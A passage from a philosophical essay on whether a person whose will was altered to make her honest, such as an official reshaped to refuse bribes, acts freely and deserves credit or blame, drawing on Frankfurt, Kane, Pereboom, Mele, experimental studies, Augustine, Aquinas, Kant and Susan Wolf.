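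Michaud raises the more basic objection that even Jones lacks a mechanism that responds to reasons, because with Black standing by, no reason for accepting the bribe could lead Jones to accept it. Fischer answers by asking what the deliberation Jones actually used would have led him to do if Black had not been there. This seems reasonable, since we can call a car's brakes sound even while the car is chained to a wall. Susan Wolf also connects freedom with reasons, but she asks only whether a person can act well for the right reasons.

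### Being the source of the act

Some incompatibilists care less about alternatives than about where an act comes from. They hold that the official is not the ultimate source of her refusal if something outside her control was enough to bring it about, unless she helped to produce that cause through her earlier undetermined choices. On this view she is not the ultimate source, because the alteration was enough to make her refuse and she played no part in producing the alteration.

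The official might meet Plantinga's looser requirement, under which a determined act can be free only if it grew out of the person's own earlier, undetermined act. Suppose the shaper chose her because she had freely taken bribes. Her own undetermined acts would then be among the causes of her refusal, but it would be absurd to credit her with honesty because she used to be corrupt. Plantinga claimed only that the condition is necessary for freedom, not that it is sufficient. A libertarian has to add that the earlier acts led to the later one in the right way, by forming the person's character.

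Mackie doubted that leaving a choice undetermined could improve it. If people's characters determine their choices, a God who made those characters could have made better ones. Otherwise, Mackie thought, the choices must be random, and he could not see how randomness could be a feature of anyone's will or what merit a random act would have. If nothing about an official determined whether she took a bribe, her taking it would be more like a chance event than a free choice.

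The American philosopher Robert Kane has given one of the best-known libertarian answers. He accepts that character may settle most of what we do, but he thinks it was formed partly by "self-forming" choices, which people make when their motives conflict. When the official was offered her first bribe, she had debts, but she had also sworn an oath. On Kane's account, she was trying to bring herself both to take the money and to refuse it, and undetermined activity in her brain meant that neither effort was certain to succeed. Whichever effort succeeded, she would have done something she was trying to do, for reasons she had.

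Kane compares this with a man who angrily swings his arm at a glass table. It may be undetermined whether he hits it hard enough to break it, but if it breaks, he broke it and is to blame. Choices like the official's first one also explain how she could be responsible for yesterday's bribe even if she was bound to take it by then.

This answers part of Mackie's challenge, because a person can make an undetermined choice for reasons, and such a choice isn't random. Bishop describes two other accounts of how an undetermined act can avoid being random. In the first, a person's reasons cause her act but only make it probable. In the second, the person herself causes the act, and no set of earlier events fully accounts for her doing so.

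Mackie's question about value is harder to answer. If the official's first choice were replayed with the same debts, oath and efforts, she might choose the other option, and nothing about her would explain the difference. Kane would say that she is responsible either way. Even if she is, it is not clear what chance adds that would be worth all the wrongdoing it makes possible.

Today's refusal is not free by Kane's standard. The official sees no reason to take the money, so her motives don't conflict and she isn't making a self-forming choice. Her past self-forming choices formed the character that the shaper replaced. If the shaper had instead made her scruples about as strong as her greed, today's choice could have been self-forming, but she might have kept the envelope.

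### Defending free will without incompatibilism

Bishop argues that incompatibilism helps defenders of free will less than they suppose. He thinks sensible libertarians require an undetermined step between a person's motives and her act, but not between the world and her first motives, because nobody creates herself. God could therefore give people starting motives that make right acts very likely and, like Black, step in if someone was still about to do wrong.

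Most of the time God would do nothing, and people would act freely even by libertarian standards. In the other, rare cases, God would directly cause the act that the person's own reasons already favoured. Bishop grants that libertarians would not call such an act free, but he thinks it would be so close to a free one that the difference couldn't justify allowing all the evil that people do. A libertarian can answer that what matters is that the agent brings about the act herself. Bishop thinks theists will find this hard to maintain, since they believe people depend on God for all their powers of action.

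Bishop then offers defenders of free will an argument that even compatibilists could use. Freedom may be necessary for some further good that outweighs moral evil, rather than being that good itself, and God would spoil this further good by ensuring that everyone behaved well. Bishop suggests loving relationships that nobody has contrived. Suppose a woman discovered that a powerful outsider had secretly arranged every choice she and her partner made in forming and maintaining their relationship. She could justifiably feel betrayed and value the relationship less. A matchmaker who merely introduced them would not have this effect. So a compatibilist could agree that the altered official refuses freely and still think that a world full of people like her would lack something important.

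Bishop says it is impossible to settle conclusively whether uncontrived love is worth so much evil. That uncertainty is enough to answer an opponent who claims to have proved a contradiction. But the argument could also create a problem for believers, because a God who knowingly creates a deterministic world also knows every relationship that will follow, and may be unable to avoid contriving them all. Bishop leaves open whether God could avoid this by creating a world in which some things are undetermined.

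The official differs from the people Mackie imagined in that they would have been good from the start, so they could have grown up taking responsibility for their own way of deliberating. This difference matters on Fischer and Ravizza's account but not on the others. The table assumes that God or the shaper made the refusal certain, that the person approves of her own honesty, and that she would still respond to a good reason for taking the money.

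| Account | What it requires | The altered official | A person created honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hume and Flew | She would have taken the bribe if she had wanted to | Free | Free |
| Frankfurt (1971) | The desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by | Free | Free |
| Fischer and Ravizza | Her act comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is her own | Probably not responsible | Probably responsible |
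| Libertarian: open alternatives | She could have taken the bribe, given the same past and laws | Not free | Not free |
| Libertarian: ultimate source | Nothing outside her control ensured the refusal, unless her own earlier undetermined choices helped produce it | Not free | Not free |

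## Who is responsible when someone else designed the will

The accounts of Hume, Flew and Frankfurt imply that the altered official refuses the bribe freely, even though a shaper made her someone who would. Many people find this hard to accept, and incompatibilists have built what philosophers call a manipulation argument on that reaction. If a person isn't responsible for what she does when another agent designed her will, and if determinism leaves everyone in much the same position, then nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for anything. The standard examples involve murders, so they raise the question of blame before that of credit.

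### Professor Plum and Ernie

The American philosopher Derk Pereboom describes four cases in which Professor Plum kills a woman named White for selfish reasons. De Marco and Cyr explain in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024) that Plum meets several compatibilist conditions for responsibility. His thinking responds to reasons, for example, and he approves of the desires he acts on.

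1. The button: neuroscientists who control Plum's brain remotely press a button just before he starts to think about what to do. It makes his reasoning so egoistic that he is certain to decide to kill White, which he would not otherwise have done.
2. The programme: the neuroscientists do nothing on the day, because they programmed Plum in advance to behave as they intend.
3. The upbringing: Plum grows up in an egoistic society, which gives him the same tendencies with the same result.
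4. The ordinary case: Plum lives in a deterministic world, acquires the same tendencies without any manipulators and kills White.

Pereboom holds that Plum is not responsible in the button case and that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that affects his responsibility. It follows that Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary case either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determined his decision in all four cases.

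An argument made in small steps can go wrong because differences that look trivial one at a time may add up. In the button case, the interference happens on the day of the murder. In later cases it happens in Plum's early life, and in the ordinary case there is no interference and nobody plans for him to kill White.

Alfred Mele, an American philosopher who is undecided about compatibilism, offers a one-step argument. A goddess named Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the exact state of her deterministic universe and all its laws, so she can work out what any embryo would grow up to do. She assembles a zygote, or fertilised egg, in a woman named Mary, knowing it will become a man named Ernie who will bring about the event. Suppose the event is the death of Ernie's aunt, whom he poisons for her money. Ernie is sane and self-controlled, and acts on his own careful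 judgement.

Mele's first premise is that Ernie is not responsible, because of how Diana produced his zygote. The second is that, as far as responsibility goes, Ernie's zygote doesn't differ significantly from any normal one in a deterministic universe. Mele concludes that determinism rules out responsibility.

Mickelson (2020), in *The Zygote Argument Is Still Invalid*, objects that the argument's conclusion goes beyond its premises. The premises show at most that nobody is free in a deterministic universe, without showing that determinism is the reason. Perhaps nobody could be free in any universe, deterministic or not. This is a fair criticism of the argument's wording, but it does little to help compatibilists, because their view requires at least some people in deterministic universes to be free.

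### Holding the designed person responsible

Compatibilists who take the "hard line" reject the first premise and say that Plum and Ernie are responsible. Frankfurt did so without hesitation, because he thought the origin of the conditions that led to a person's choice makes no difference to that person's freedom.

Michael McKenna's *A Hard-Line Reply to Pereboom's Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (2008) defends a more cautious version by taking the four cases in reverse order. He argues that someone with an open mind about determinism has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in the ordinary case. If no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that affects responsibility, they should be just as undecided about whether he is responsible in the button case.

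This blocks Pereboom's argument without showing that Plum is responsible. Accepting it also means giving up a fairly confident judgement about the button because we lack one about ordinary determinism, when we would normally use the clear case to settle the unclear one. McKenna answers that our sense of who deserves blame developed alongside everyday practices, and that we shouldn't rely on it much in situations so unlike them. He adds that real people sometimes change radically without foreseeing or controlling it, as some new parents and religious converts report, and we still hold them responsible. But a convert can usually weigh her new faith against her earlier convictions, whereas a thorough shaper would have removed the official's.

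The hard line has milder versions. McKenna has suggested that a manipulated person is fully responsible for what she does afterwards, but for fewer things than other people are, because she had no part in forming the character she acts from. Others say she is responsible to a lesser degree.

De Marco and Cyr test whether we excuse Plum only because we are angry with the neuroscientists. They describe Natalie, one of the kindest people alive until an electromagnetic storm alters her brain overnight. She wakes up with a murderer's values, thinks things over and kills her neighbour. No one manipulated her, so there is no manipulator to be angry with, yet many people would still hesitate to blame her. This hesitation counts against the hard line, but it doesn't help Pereboom much, since ordinary people in a deterministic world don't have their values replaced overnight.

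### How the person came to have that character

Natalie is a variation on Mele's character Sally. Mele first describes Chuck, who enjoys killing people. When Chuck was younger he had qualms about his cruelty, so he freely set out to get rid of them and succeeded. Sally was gentle until a team of psychologists erased her values while she slept and implanted Chuck's. The next day she kills a neighbour she has always found unpleasant. Chuck and Sally now have much the same values and the same ability to reason about them, but most of us would blame only Chuck.

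Historical accounts attribute the difference to how each came to have those values. Chuck used his own capacities to form his character, while the psychologists bypassed Sally's. Mele takes this approach, as do Fischer and Ravizza, who require that the mechanism behind an act be the person's own. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, goes further and argues that a person under direct manipulation isn't exercising intentional agency at all. That may be right about Plum at the moment the button takes effect. It is harder to believe about the official, who notices the envelope, considers it and hands it back hours after the shaper has finished.

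Ernie is the difficult case for historical accounts, because Diana finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass, and he then grew up like anyone else. Fischer accepts that Ernie can still be responsible for what he does. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, he supposes instead that a couple, John and Mary, conceived Ernie intending that he would perform a certain act thirty years later. Fischer thinks their intention has no bearing on whether the adult Ernie is responsible for that act, and he sees no reason to treat Diana's intention differently.

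A compatibilist can therefore excuse Sally and still hold Ernie responsible. This seems more plausible than treating them alike, because Sally lost a character she had helped to form, while Ernie had no earlier character to lose. Diana's certainty of getting what she wanted changes nothing in Ernie's life or in his thinking about his aunt, though someone might object that John and Mary had no such certainty.

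Libertarians have their own difficulty with cases like Sally's. In one example, psychologists alter a woman named Paru in the same way, but her world is not deterministic. She dislikes her neighbours, who are twins. Until she decides, it remains open whether she will kill one twin, kill the other or lose consciousness. Paru has the kind of alternatives libertarians require, but she seems no more to blame than Sally. If so, the manipulation excuses her, and determinism plays no part. De Marco and Cyr point out that nobody has yet produced a convincing example of this kind about someone like Ernie, whom a designer shaped from the beginning. Still, Paru's case shows that a shaper could not make the official responsible merely by adding some chance to her decisions.

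### God as the author of sin

Some believers hold that God determines everything people do. Flew, who defended compatibilism about natural causes, compared such a God to a hypnotist whose subjects later carry out his suggestions. The subjects do what they want, but the hypnotist made them want it. Katherin Rogers puts God in the place of the neuroscientists in her "divine controller argument" (*Faith and Philosophy*, 2012). God could work entirely through a person's ordinary upbringing and motives, without a button or an implant. This makes it harder for a compatibilist to distinguish people whom God controls from people whom nature determines.

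The objection that determinism makes God the author of sin claims both that God is to blame for human sins and that humans are not. The first claim could be true without the second, because two people can be fully to blame for one murder, as when a husband hires a killer.

If God literally did everything, creatures would do nothing, and only God would be responsible for anything. Hunt (2002), in *The Compatibility of Divine Determinism and Human Freedom*, calls a being "omnificent" if something it does is causally sufficient for each thing that happens and nothing else is. Hunt notes that theologians from Augustine to Calvin came close to this doctrine but did not accept it. A compatibilist can avoid it by saying that God determines what people do *through* their own desires and decisions, which are then also sufficient for their acts.

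Cowan's *Compatibilism and the Sinlessness of the Redeemed in Heaven* (2011) defends compatibilism against Timothy Pawl and Kevin Timpe, who had argued that it undermines the free will defence and makes God the author of sin. Writing for the Evangelical Philosophical Society, Cowan complained that critics too quickly dismiss the compatibilist answer to why nobody sins in heaven.

A compatibilist can say that God may be responsible for a sin without being to blame for it if he had a good enough reason, as the mother had for getting her daughter vaccinated. The compatibilist can add that Plantinga's God is in a similar position, because he too creates Curley knowing that Curley will take the bribe.

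The comparison with Plantinga's God only goes so far. The compatibilist's God could have given Curley a better character, so he needs some reason other than freedom for preferring the Curley who takes bribes. So Cowan may be right that determinism leaves sinners responsible, but it also deprives God of the excuse that Plantinga offered. (In the world Mackie wanted, the objection would never come up, since there would be no sins for God to be the author of.)

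Patrick Todd bases a related argument on who is entitled to blame. In his example, God creates a deterministic universe knowing that Ernie will kill a man named Jones for selfish reasons. It would be outrageous for God to blame Ernie afterwards. Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie is not blameworthy, and he concludes that compatibilism is false.

Paul Russell had already offered a different explanation, that the manipulated person is responsible but the manipulator has lost the standing to blame him. A thief who trains a boy to pick pockets can't decently lecture him about stealing, but the boy's victims can. Matt King adds that Todd's explanation doesn't fit the reaction it is meant to explain. If Ernie were blameless, it would be a mistake for anyone to blame him, yet it seems especially wrong for God to do so.

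This is a good answer to Todd, but a weaker one to Pereboom and Mele, because many people feel that Ernie isn't to blame even when they ignore Diana's opinion of him. A compatibilist has to combine it with either the hard line or a historical account.

### What people say about manipulated agents

Both Pereboom and Mele rely on the reader to agree that the manipulated person is not responsible. Psychologists and philosophers have tested whether people agree.

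In *Manipulating Morality*, Phillips and Shaw (2015) told 78 people about industrial workers who raid a village during a food shortage, stealing from the farmers and killing innocent people. In one version the government had caused the shortage so that the workers would attack, and in the other it had caused the shortage by accident. Nothing suggested that the workers knew of any plan. Readers still blamed the workers less when the government had intended the raid, by 0.62 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect.

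In a second study, with 334 people, the government always wanted the workers to attack a particular village, and the workers attacked either that village or another one. Readers blamed the workers slightly less (by 0.22 standard deviations) when they attacked the intended village. They blamed the government equally in both versions.

In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) tested which part of manipulation excuses people, using seven experiments with 480 people in each. In one story, a businessman outside a Manhattan café knocks over a table in order to kill the man opposite him. In some versions, a tourist on top of a skyscraper brings this about by dropping something. It made no detectable difference to how responsible participants judged the businessman to be whether a human or a pigeon dropped the object,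 whether the drop was deliberate or accidental, or whether the tourist foresaw what the businessman would do.

Whether the tourist intended the businessman's act or the death made some difference, but whether the tourist bypassed his reasoning mattered far more. In one version, the tourist drops a nut into a cup of coffee, knowing that the businessman would rather kill someone than be scalded. In another, the tourist drops in a drug that makes him want to kill. Across six such stories, bypassing the killer's reasoning lowered his average responsibility rating from 5.42 to 3.63 on a seven-point scale, a drop of about 1.2 standard deviations, and was the only factor that brought the average below the midpoint.

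Murray and Lombrozo conclude that the two premises of a manipulation argument can't both be true if we go by ordinary judgements. People excuse someone whose reasoning a manipulator has bypassed, but determinism doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning. This fits the historical accounts well.

Ernie's case is different because Diana bypasses nothing. In *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, Cova gave 532 people stories based on Mele's, in which the designed man is called Bill. Among those who read that a goddess had created Bill knowing for certain that he would kill his aunt, 86% gave answers that on balance held him responsible. Their responsibility ratings were lower than those for a Bill whom nobody had designed, but didn't differ significantly from those for a Bill whom the goddess created with only a 95% chance that he would kill. Apparently the design lowered the ratings, rather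 than the determinism.

Mele doubts that untrained people's judgements carry much weight on such questions, and would rather ask people who have thought hard about free will and remain undecided. Polls can't settle whether Ernie is responsible, but they show that most readers don't share the reaction Mele's argument starts from.

### Credit for designed goodness

Suppose the psychologists had given Chuck the gentle values Sally used to have, and he spent the next day doing charitable things that would have been unthinkable to him before. Some philosophers, including Dana Nelkin, hold that responsibility requires only the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. On that view, Chuck and the altered official both deserve praise. Sally might deserve no blame, because the psychologists took that ability from her. De Marco and Cyr report that many people would still give Chuck no credit.

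Cova's participants were more generous. Each of his studies included both good and bad acts. In a pilot study, a scientist secretly raised Bill from infancy either to kill a woman or to save her. In the next, a goddess designed him either to kill his aunt or pay for a homeless shelter. In the last, she designed him either to keep a lost wallet or return it. The table gives average responsibility scores on a scale from −3 to 3.

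| Bill's act | People in the comparison or study | Bad act: designed | Bad act: not designed | Good act: designed | Good act: not designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing or saving a woman | 391 | 1.29 | 2.61 | 1.31 | 1.44 |
| Killing his aunt or funding a shelter | 532 | 1.90 | 2.73 | 1.66 | 1.82 |
| Keeping or returning a wallet | 512 | 0.85 | 1.25 | 1.82 | 1.87 |

For bad acts, the gaps between the designed and the undesigned Bill are roughly 1.3, 0.7 and 0.3 standard deviations. For good acts, they are all below 0.2, and none was statistically significant. The wallet results are the weakest. Cova at first found no effect of design there, possibly because even the comparison group had read about a goddess who could predict Bill's conduct. He then recruited a new group whose story contained no goddess, but the difference between good and bad acts still fell just short of statistical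 significance.

Cova's explanation draws on earlier work by Chandra Sripada, who argued in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (2011) that people excuse a manipulated killer when they think the killing doesn't reflect who he is deep down. Other research has found that people tend to believe everyone is good deep down. They would therefore suspect that a designed murderer isn't acting as his true self, but readily accept that a designed benefactor is. If this is correct, the public might happily credit people whom a superintelligence had improved, but for a poor reason, since believing that people are good deep down is no evidence that the official's honesty is her own.

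Participants who read about the designed Bill returning the wallet were less inclined to say that he did so of his own free will (1.74, compared with 2.42 for the undesigned Bill), but they thought he deserved almost exactly as much praise.

An example of Wes Morriston's suggests that the designer doesn't have to earn the credit just because the designed person doesn't. Talbott (2009), in *God, Freedom, and Human Agency*, discusses the example. Bonnie Chance comes into existence by pure chance, with a nature that never lets her choose what she sees to be less than the best. Morriston says that Bonnie's nature is responsible for her good behaviour, and Bonnie herself is not. Nobody designed her, so on his view nobody earns the credit. Talbott replies by asking who "Bonnie herself" is supposed to be once we set aside her character, desires and judgement. He thinks she acts freely if she is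 a rational agent who sees what is best and does it for that reason.

Talbott's reply works better for a person created good than for the official. We can easily say who she was apart from her new honesty, since she took bribes until yesterday. McKenna's suggestion seems to fit her case best. She may deserve some credit for handing back today's bribe, but none for having become a person who would. Any credit for that change belongs to the shaper and depends on the shaper's motives and on whether the shaper was entitled to make the change. A rival developer who altered her to ruin a competitor would deserve no credit.

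### Answering for mistakes

Now suppose the alteration works too well. A hospital director brings the official a box of chocolates with an urgent building application, and the official rejects the application as corrupt. Patients suffer from the delay. The shaper never wanted this, and the official believed she was doing right.

*Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) distinguishes between a "decider", who sets a goal, and an "implementer", who carries it out. Deciders are responsible because of what they believe, want and intend. People may also hold implementers responsible, partly because they know what they are trying to accomplish, even if they don't know why, and partly because they directly cause the outcome. The official is something like an implementer, but she doesn't know that there is a decider. An employee who receives a bad order knows that someone gave it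 and can refuse, so it would be unfair to blame the official as much as the employee.

Blaming the shaper does not automatically excuse the official, and both could deserve a great deal of blame. Phillips and Shaw tested whether blame for a manipulator reduces blame for the person manipulated, with 189 people and again with 405, using four stories. How much readers excused the manipulated person depended on how far they thought the manipulator had *made* that person act, not on how badly they thought the manipulator had behaved.

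Their village study suggests a less welcome possibility, that the public might judge the official more harshly for a mistake nobody intended than for one the shaper had planned, even though she could not have told the two apart. People in the study blamed the workers a little more when the attack departed from the government's plan, and the hospital decision also departed from the shaper's plan. The shaper can't escape responsibility by saying the mistake was unplanned, just as an engineer who didn't intend a bridge to fall still has to answer for a careless design. If the official later learns what happened to her and keeps rejecting applications without checking her judgement, more of the responsibility becomes hers.

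## Whether being unable to do wrong makes a person more free

Some philosophers and theologians would say that the altered official might be more free because she cannot bring herself to take a bribe. Theologians call the inability to do moral wrong impeccability, and the idea that it perfects freedom is much older than Mackie's puzzle.

### From Augustine to Aquinas

Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa, distinguished two kinds of freedom at the end of *The City of God*, finished in about 426. The first humans could either sin or refrain, while the redeemed in heaven will be unable to sin. Augustine ranked the second kind of freedom higher. In *‘Upright, Whole, and Free’*, Timpe (2018) quotes his reason, that the redeemed will no longer delight in sinning. On this view, a man who enjoys cheating his customers is a little like an addict. Losing that enjoyment would free him without taking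 away any ability he had reason to keep.

Augustine also argued that if only someone who can will both good and evil is free, then God is not free, because God cannot will evil. He preferred to say that God acts under a "blessed necessity". Timpe, in *The Best Thing in Life is Free*, agrees that some kinds of necessity are compatible with freedom.

Wes Morriston, who invented Bonnie Chance, uses the same thought against the free will defence. He asks why lacking the freedom to choose between good and evil is not a defect in God, if that freedom is so valuable in humans. And if God is none the worse for lacking it, wouldn't we have been better off without it too? Timpe answers that God's inability to sin comes from God's own nature, not from anything outside God. A human whose choices had always depended entirely on outside causes would be neither free nor responsible. Timpe can still agree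 with Augustine about the saints, because he thinks they helped to form the characters that now keep them from sinning. But he would not say the same of someone a shaper had made sinless.

Anselm, an eleventh-century monk who became Archbishop of Canterbury, defined freedom of choice in *On Free Will* as the power to keep uprightness of will for its own sake. A will is upright when it wills what it ought to. A merchant who gives honest weight only to keep his customers isn't keeping uprightness for its own sake. Anselm left the power to abandon uprightness out of his definition. He held that God and the good angels are free although they cannot sin, and that someone who has a good thing so securely that he can't lose it is freer than someone who can.

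Anselm might still have objected to a shaper. In *On the Fall of the Devil* he imagined God making an angel in stages. An angel that desired only happiness could not help pursuing it, and would be neither just nor unjust. The same would be true of an angel that desired only what is right. To be just, the angel needs both desires, so that it can hold on to justice when happiness seems to lie elsewhere. Allen, in *Freedom and Reason*, reads Anselm as requiring a free agent to have more than one basic drive and to be the source of its own choices, though Anselm did not think it must always be able to choose otherwise. Anselm would not call the official just if a shaper had left her with no motive except honesty, even though she would behave perfectly.

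In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas compared choosing with reasoning. A mathematician who can derive many theorems from the same axioms is skilled, but deriving something that contradicts the axioms is a mistake, not a further skill. In the same way, Aquinas held, freedom includes being able to choose among different ways of pursuing a good end, but choosing against that end is a failure of freedom. He concluded that angels who cannot sin are freer than humans who can. In his view, the power to choose evil shows that a person has free choice, much as catching a cold shows that he is alive, but freedom does not require it.

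Aquinas also explained how the good could fix a person's will without coercing it. According to *In the Beatific Vision, Both Freedom and Necessity* (Noia, 2018), Aquinas thought people who see God cannot help loving him, because they clearly see something good in every respect. This would be true of anyone who saw God, whatever their character.

Ordinary goods do not have this effect. Honesty may be much better than a bribe, but the money is still a reason to take the bribe. On Aquinas's theory, then, showing the official very clearly that honesty is better would not guarantee that she would choose it.

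### Kant's holy will and Huxley's clock

Immanuel Kant's account of a will that cannot do wrong does not appeal to a vision of God. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a holy will is one that by its own nature always wills what the moral law requires. It has no duties in the usual sense, since "ought" applies only to beings who might do otherwise. Humans experience the moral law as a command because they have inclinations that can conflict with it. In a later work, Kant refused to define freedom as the ability to choose for or against this law. He considered the possibility of straying from reason an incapacity, unlike the ability to follow it.

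Kant thought humans could keep getting closer to holiness but never reach it. Holiness in his sense also requires more than good behaviour. An official who turned down bribes because she had lost all interest in money would act as a holy will acts, but the moral law would not be her reason.

In an 1870 lecture on Descartes, the English biologist T. H. Huxley said that if some great power offered to make him always think what is true and do what is right, he would accept at once, even if it meant becoming a sort of clock that had to be wound up every morning. He cared only about the freedom to do right, and was ready to part with the freedom to do wrong "on the cheapest terms".

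Augustine, Aquinas and Kant were describing beings who do right because they grasp what is good. They would not have called Huxley free if he did right the way a clock shows the right time, without understanding it. Huxley partly meets this objection by asking for true thoughts as well as right acts, though he doesn't say whether those thoughts would cause his acts. His bargain also differs from what happened to the official, because he accepts it himself and assumes that the power making the offer knows what is right.

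### Susan Wolf's Reason View

The philosopher Susan Wolf has defended a secular version of the idea. Wolf (1980), in *Asymmetrical freedom*, argued that a person who does the right thing for the right reasons is free even if something determined her to do it, whereas a person who does wrong is free and responsible only if she could have done otherwise. Wolf (1990) developed this into her Reason View in *Freedom Within Reason*.

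Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, explain the dilemma the book begins with. It seems that a responsible person's self must not be the product of anything outside it. But either something made her what she is or nothing did, and it is hard to see how she could have made herself. If we drop the requirement, we have to explain why some people who act on their own values still don't seem responsible.

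JoJo, an example Wolf introduced in a 1987 paper, seems to be such a person. His father, a brutal dictator, brought him up to share his values, and as an adult JoJo is just as cruel. He approves of the desires he acts on, so on Frankfurt's account his will is free. Russell (2024) explains in *Deep Responsibility and “Morality”* that Wolf nevertheless thinks JoJo is not responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to tell right from wrong or to correct the values it gave him. Similarly, Wolf thinks we hold slaveowners in the 1850s and Nazis in the 1930s less than fully responsible because their societies strongly encouraged what they did.

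According to Wolf, JoJo lacks the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons, or to act in accordance with "the True and the Good". To have this ability, a person must be able to recognise what is right and to act on that knowledge. Wolf thinks this is all the freedom that responsibility requires. (She doesn't suppose that there is always a single right answer. Several options may be good, and a free person can choose among them.)

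Some philosophers think freedom also requires the ability to act against reason. Wolf asks why anyone would want that ability. In her example, a woman sees a boy drowning and jumps in to save him. She understands the situation so well, and her moral commitment is so strong, that she could not have left him there. Being able to walk away would not have made her rescue any freer.

In the 1980 article, as Allen explains, Wolf contrasts a man who is generous only to please his mother with one who has learned from other people's generosity that it is good. Perhaps neither man can act otherwise, but the second acts for the right reason, and he would do something else if there were a better reason to. Wolf sees no conflict in explaining his conduct both by his past and by the goodness of generosity.

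Praise and blame both require the ability to do right for the right reasons, and their different standards follow from this. Someone who does right for the right reasons had this ability, even if she couldn't have done anything else. Someone who does wrong had it only if she could have done right instead, so blame requires that she could have done otherwise.

There is also a moral reason to be stricter about blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, blame gets far more attention than praise, partly because philosophers often think it makes a person liable to a sanction. Nelkin, who defends a view close to Wolf's, argues that it is unfair to blame people who had no opportunity to avoid wrongdoing.

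### Objections to the asymmetry

Fischer and Ravizza think that neither praise nor blame requires an alternative. In one of their examples, Martha dives into the sea to save a child without considering anything else. Had she thought of staying on the beach, irresistible guilt would have driven her into the water. In another, Joe pushes a child off a pier. Like Black in Frankfurt's example, a man named Max was ready to make him do it, using a device in Joe's brain, but never needed to. Neither Martha nor Joe could have done otherwise, yet she seems to deserve praise and he blame.

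A defender of Wolf can reply that Max's device, not Joe's own psychology, made it impossible for him to spare the child. Wolf's more careful statements concern people whose psychology determines them to do wrong. Fischer and Ravizza therefore change the example so that Max implants in Joe an irresistible desire to push the child, which would take effect only if Joe began to hesitate. Joe's psychology now makes the killing inevitable, but the implanted desire plays no part in what he does, and he still seems to be to blame.

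This is a good objection to the asymmetry as Wolf states it, but Fischer and Ravizza suggest a weaker version that might be true. It covers only cases in which whatever makes an act inevitable actually helps produce it. In such cases, some people who do right are responsible, but nobody who does wrong is. The weaker version is enough for the official's case, because the alteration produces her refusals.

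Fischer and Ravizza also object that the asymmetry might leave nobody to blame. If determinism is true, causes beyond people's control make every wrong act inevitable. Wolf answers with a story. God wants a world of people whose psychology leaves their choices open, and the best such world happens to be made of matter that obeys deterministic laws. In that world, a professor named Rose watches television when she should be grading exams. The laws of physics prevented her from doing anything else, but her psychology didn't, and God chose the physical facts to fit her choice. Wolf thinks Rose could have graded the exams in the sense that matters for blame.

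Fischer and Ravizza suspect that we accept this because so little is at stake. Someone who thinks blame requires an alternative should find it unfair to blame a murderer who was physically unable to do anything except pull the trigger. Fischer and Ravizza also imagine God choosing the physical facts first and fitting Rose's psychology to them. Rose would be exactly the same either way, so God's priorities can't settle whether she is to blame.

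Russell doubts that Rose is so different from JoJo, because a full account of her upbringing, worries and lack of sleep might explain her lapse just as well as JoJo's childhood explains his cruelty. Allen raises the opposite difficulty, that if nothing about a wrongdoer determined that she would do wrong, her act looks like an unfortunate accident.

R. Jay Wallace avoids these problems by giving up the asymmetry. As Russell describes his view, a person is open to blame if she has the general power to grasp moral reasons and control her conduct by them, even if she could not have used it on that occasion. We can reasonably expect a professional athlete to make an easy catch, even on the day he drops one. This seems right for criticism, but a player suffers little for dropping a catch. It is less clear that we could fairly imprison someone for failing to use a power she could not have used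 at the time.

Others doubt what Wolf says about JoJo. She assumes that most people would share her reaction to him, but Faraci and Shoemaker, in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, report experimental data that do not seem to support this assumption. Russell points out that JoJo, unlike an animal or a small child, can understand other people's values and why they resent him. Russell would consider him blameworthy, though terribly unlucky in his upbringing. Wolf could reply that knowing what other people object to is different from being able to see that they are right. For example, an atheist may know exactly what a religion forbids and see no reason to obey.

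Most of these objections are about blame. Someone could accept them all and still agree with Wolf, as Fischer and Ravizza do, that a person who cannot do wrong may be responsible for doing right. Thomas Reid would have disagreed. An ancient author wrote that the Roman statesman Cato was good because he could not be otherwise. Reid thought that this, taken literally, praised Cato's constitution rather than Cato, who had no more made his constitution than he had brought himself into existence. Whether inevitable goodness earns praise is a separate question from whether it is free, but Reid's remark suggests that the source of a person's constitution may affect her freedom.

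### When the shaper is right

In another of Fischer and Ravizza's cases, a woman named Maxine uses a device in Martha's brain to make her rescue the child. They think Martha is not responsible for this rescue, so people are not always responsible for the good acts they inevitably do. Martha's case differs from Wolf's example because the child's danger moved Wolf's rescuer to act. If the child had only been playing, Wolf's rescuer would have stayed on the beach, but Martha would still have dived in if Maxine had used the device.

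Talbott thinks an alcoholic who judges it best to refuse a drink, but can't, is not free. A mother who finds it unthinkable to abandon her baby does care for it freely, because abandoning it would go against her own reasonable judgement. She also differs from a boy in an example of William Rowe's, whose teacher gives him electric shocks until he can't help saying "Yes sir!" to every order. The boy has made no judgement about whether to say it. As with Bonnie Chance, Talbott thinks a person is free if they judge reasonably what is best and do it for that reason.

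The altered official could meet this standard. Talbott even thinks it is contradictory to say that someone manipulated a person into a true belief that she holds for the right sort of reasons. Suppose that God, or a scientist working on a zygote, makes a person who later feels the heat of a fire and concludes that fire burns. She has followed the evidence, and nobody has interfered with her reasoning.

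The official's case is harder because she woke up already holding her conclusion. But a pupil who copies an answer from the back of the book can work through the problem afterwards and come to understand it as well as anyone. If the official can examine the case against bribery, and would notice if it were a bad one, then she now stays honest partly because of reasons. She is more like the glued needle if she would find any argument for honesty convincing, however poor.

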